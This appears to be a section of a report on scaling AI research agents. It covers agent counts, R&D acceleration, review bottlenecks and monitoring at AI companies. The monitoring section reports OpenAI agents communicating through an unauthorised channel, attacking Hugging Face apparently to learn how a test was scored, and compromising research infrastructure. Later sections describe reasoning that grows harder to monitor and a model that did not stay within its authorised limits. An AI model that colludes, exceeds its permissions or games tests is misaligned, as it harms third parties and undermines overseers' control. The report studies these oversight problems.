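| Agent teams | Model, type of team, number of agents | Tools, instructions, total reasoning budget | Vertical overall, horizontal for work that divides easily |
| Building applications | Number of agents | Type of task | Teams of about eight, on cost alone |
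| Oversight games | Ability of the overseer and its opponent | Rules and number of players | Small steps in ability, if checking has the advantage |
| Correlated errors | Pairs of models | Questions | Neither, since more models add little variety and better ones err more alike |

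## What companies that run many research agents have observed

AI companies run far more research agents than any of these experiments did. They also replace their models every few months, so the number of agents and each agent's ability have risen together. Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. The company gave this figure in September, along with its estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Only some of these agents would count as automated alignment researchers, because the total includes agents doing ordinary engineering or working to make models more capable.

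Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the 26% figure, which Epoch AI developed. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with nobody involved. Less than 1% of Anthropic's work was at AL4 in February. By August, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, though none had reached AL5.

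Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The index should depend more on the model's ability than on the number of copies. Another 30,000 copies of the same model would need just as much direction as the first 30,000, whereas a model that needs less direction could move a task from AL3 to AL4. But the index could also have risen without any change in the model, because employees learned to trust Claude with larger tasks.

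The number of agents can grow faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated in November that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

The benefit to alignment also depends on what the agents work on. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Leike had hoped that alignment would gain more than the rest of the field if automation helped both equally. Anthropic's AI-driven research does seem to lean more towards safety than its other research, but most of its computing power still went to other work. The true share for safety may be higher, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

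### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

Anthropic's models are improving much more slowly than the number of agents might suggest. The company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, according to its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

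In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

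Much of the public evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

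The system card's 1.5 is at the edge of METR's confidence interval, so the two estimates are compatible. METR also had data on unreleased models, the latest of which finished training in September or October. Mowshowitz thinks these models are the deciding evidence, since with only the public ones, someone could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

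This estimate does not separate the effect of more agents from the effect of better ones. One clue is that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A better model is an obvious explanation for the increase, but by then the employees also had more practice and may have been running more agents.

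The figure of 12 is doubtful because it comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey and recommended a larger sample. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and METR's research has shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

If the 12 were right, it would imply steeply diminishing returns. In the model in which progress grows in proportion to $L^{\lambda}$, a 12-fold increase in labour that only doubles progress gives

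$$\lambda = \frac{\log 2}{\log 12} \approx 0.28.$$

This is close to the 0.3 that Greenblatt and Lifland assumed for a very large workforce. If employees overestimated the gain and it was really threefold, λ would be about 0.63. Both calculations assume that AI contributed nothing before October 2025 and everything since, so they give only a rough range.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

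A company's own figures can be too low as well as too high. METR found that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

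The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it is some evidence about crisp alignment research, such as training a model to resist jailbreaks, where researchers can measure progress in a similar way. Nobody has a comparable index for fuzzy work.

### Agents that wait for people

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on agents at customer prices, and one in ten spent more than $7,000.

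eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures the amount of work people hand to agents, not the number of researchers those agents could replace. An agent that takes all day on a job a person could finish in an hour adds a full day to the total.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The agents' output included very little high-level planning. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the success rates are least informative about the fuzzy tasks that matter most for alignment.

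Anthropic's agents also depend on people. They spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to company figures released in October and reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. By August, agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% by the following spring.

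Waiting for human decisions limits the value of extra copies. In an invented example, an agent works for 12 minutes, then needs a decision that takes a person three minutes. One person can make 20 decisions an hour, which is enough to keep five agents busy 80% of the time. With 20 agents, each gets one decision an hour and waits 80% of the time. A more capable model might work for 24 minutes before it needs a decision.

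| Time between decisions | Agent work per hour with 5 agents | Agent work per hour with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 minutes | 4.4 hours | 8 hours |

Quadrupling the original agents does not increase output, because the person is already fully occupied. The better model doubles the output of 20 agents but hardly helps with five, which seldom had to wait for the person. A developer therefore needs both more copies and more independent ones to get the full benefit. In real companies, agents probably do some of their waiting while people are asleep or in meetings, and an agent that could continue without them would reduce this too.

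But a person asked to make a decision may also notice a mistake. If the better model asks half as often, people have half as many chances to catch one. More than half of OpenAI's longer successes involved an intervention, and some might have failed if nobody had looked.

### Code that outruns review and use

Software companies have used AI longer than research teams have, and their experience suggests what may happen when output grows faster than people can handle it. In May, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. The Decoder reports that by June, human code review had become the company's new bottleneck. The amount of code had also risen eightfold, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

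*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, is named after this problem. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but developers released only 30% more software, and downloads did not rise to match. Much of the extra code apparently went into unreleased projects or into releases that few people wanted.

The comparison with alignment research is imperfect. Downloads depend on demand as well as quality, and people do not need ten times as many apps just because developers can write that many. A laboratory can use a good alignment method without releasing it to anyone. If 10,000 experiments produce one method that makes the next model safer, they may have been worth paying for even though almost all their output went unused.

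In other ways, the comparison with software is too favourable to research. Tests catch many software errors, and those that remain are often visible to users, who may report them. A mistaken safety assessment could go unnoticed until it was too late to correct, so the limit on review is more serious for alignment than for most software.

Neither study shows whether a more capable model would make review easier. Its code might have fewer faults for reviewers to find, but it would probably also write more code.

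### Monitoring copies that can communicate

No company could have people watch 30,000 agents directly. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious.

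People therefore read one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the system has marked as suspicious. This may be a sensible use of their time if the automated review ranks the transcripts well. But a harmful pattern that the monitors do not recognise could appear in thousands of transcripts without anyone seeing it. If Anthropic doubled the number of agents and people still read 50 cases, they would see one in 4,000. The low rate of blocked actions is weak evidence of good behaviour because it includes only what the monitor caught.

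Anthropic says its second system is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. An incident in July 2026 showed why this matters. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability and had tried to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

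The number of agents mattered here in a way that calculations about separate attempts leave out. Once copies can communicate, studying one reveals less about the rest, because a copy that receives messages from hundreds of others is in a different situation from a copy tested alone. Communication also makes a second opinion less independent and so less valuable, since an agent asked to check a result may already have discussed it with the agent that produced it.

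About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so copies with the same weights did not all behave alike. Copies might therefore report one another, but the incident gives little reason to rely on that.

The incident also depended on the agents' ability, because no number of agents could have caused it if they had been unable to plan an attack or find a way to communicate. Nobody has repeated the test with fewer copies or a weaker model, and it would be wrong to blame either number or ability alone. The danger at OpenAI came from communication that people did not know about. Anthropic's AARs also communicated, but on a forum that researchers could read.

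The incident slowed OpenAI's research. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A developer may therefore lose some of the speed it gains from running many agents if a containment fault forces it to stop them all at once.

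### What more capable models changed

OpenAI's newest models show some of the drawbacks of greater ability. In September, the company reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra, the text it produces while working through a problem, had become harder to monitor. Written reasoning is one of the main ways to see what an agent is doing and why, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes spot a plan to cheat before the agent acts.

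Less informative reasoning makes every copy of a model harder to check, so the benefit of a model that makes fewer mistakes could disappear if people miss more of the mistakes that remain. It is unclear how much of the change at OpenAI came from greater ability, because developers also change how they train each new model. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* only that more capable systems "can become harder to monitor".

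A more capable model can also be harder for researchers to use. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI then required its researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. The number used for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall, so total GPU use for reinforcement learning fell by about 2%.

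A developer that holds back its best model can therefore keep its chips in use with weaker ones, as plans that pause at human level would require. But this experience is only partly relevant to those plans, because the figures cover models that researchers were training and experimenting on, not the agents that did the research. The researchers also moved to other work that could use the chips. OpenAI does not say that any of the computing went to alignment, and a company following one of the published plans would have to make sure that it did.

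In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

This is a serious fault in an automated researcher, even if its research is excellent. An agent that ignores the limits of its task might use data it was told to avoid, or change the test meant to measure its work. Running more copies would create more opportunities for this. The tests did catch the problem before release, and the series continued after the decision, with Epoch AI testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Leike's hope of improving safeguards alongside a series of small upgrades depends on tests like these continuing to work.

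### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

More capable models also produced results that people could use. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with machine-checked proofs in Lean. The manuscripts included many of the recent solutions to Erdős problems. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

A more capable model has the clearest advantage in this kind of research. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, all 722 would take more than 14 years of full-time work. If every proof were in Lean and a mathematician needed an hour to check that each formal statement meant what it should, the job would take about four and a half months. The actual time is somewhere in between, because only some of the manuscripts have formal proofs, and experts would still want to understand the important ones.

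Here the more capable model produced a great deal of difficult work, though it might have been expected to write fewer, longer reports than many weaker copies would. Choosing a better model may not reduce how much a developer has to read unless the developer also limits how much the model writes.

OpenAI has not said how many copies it ran or how many attempts failed. If the model solved most problems on its first try, the results are strong evidence for vertical scaling. If each result was the one success among thousands of attempts, the number of copies contributed a great deal.
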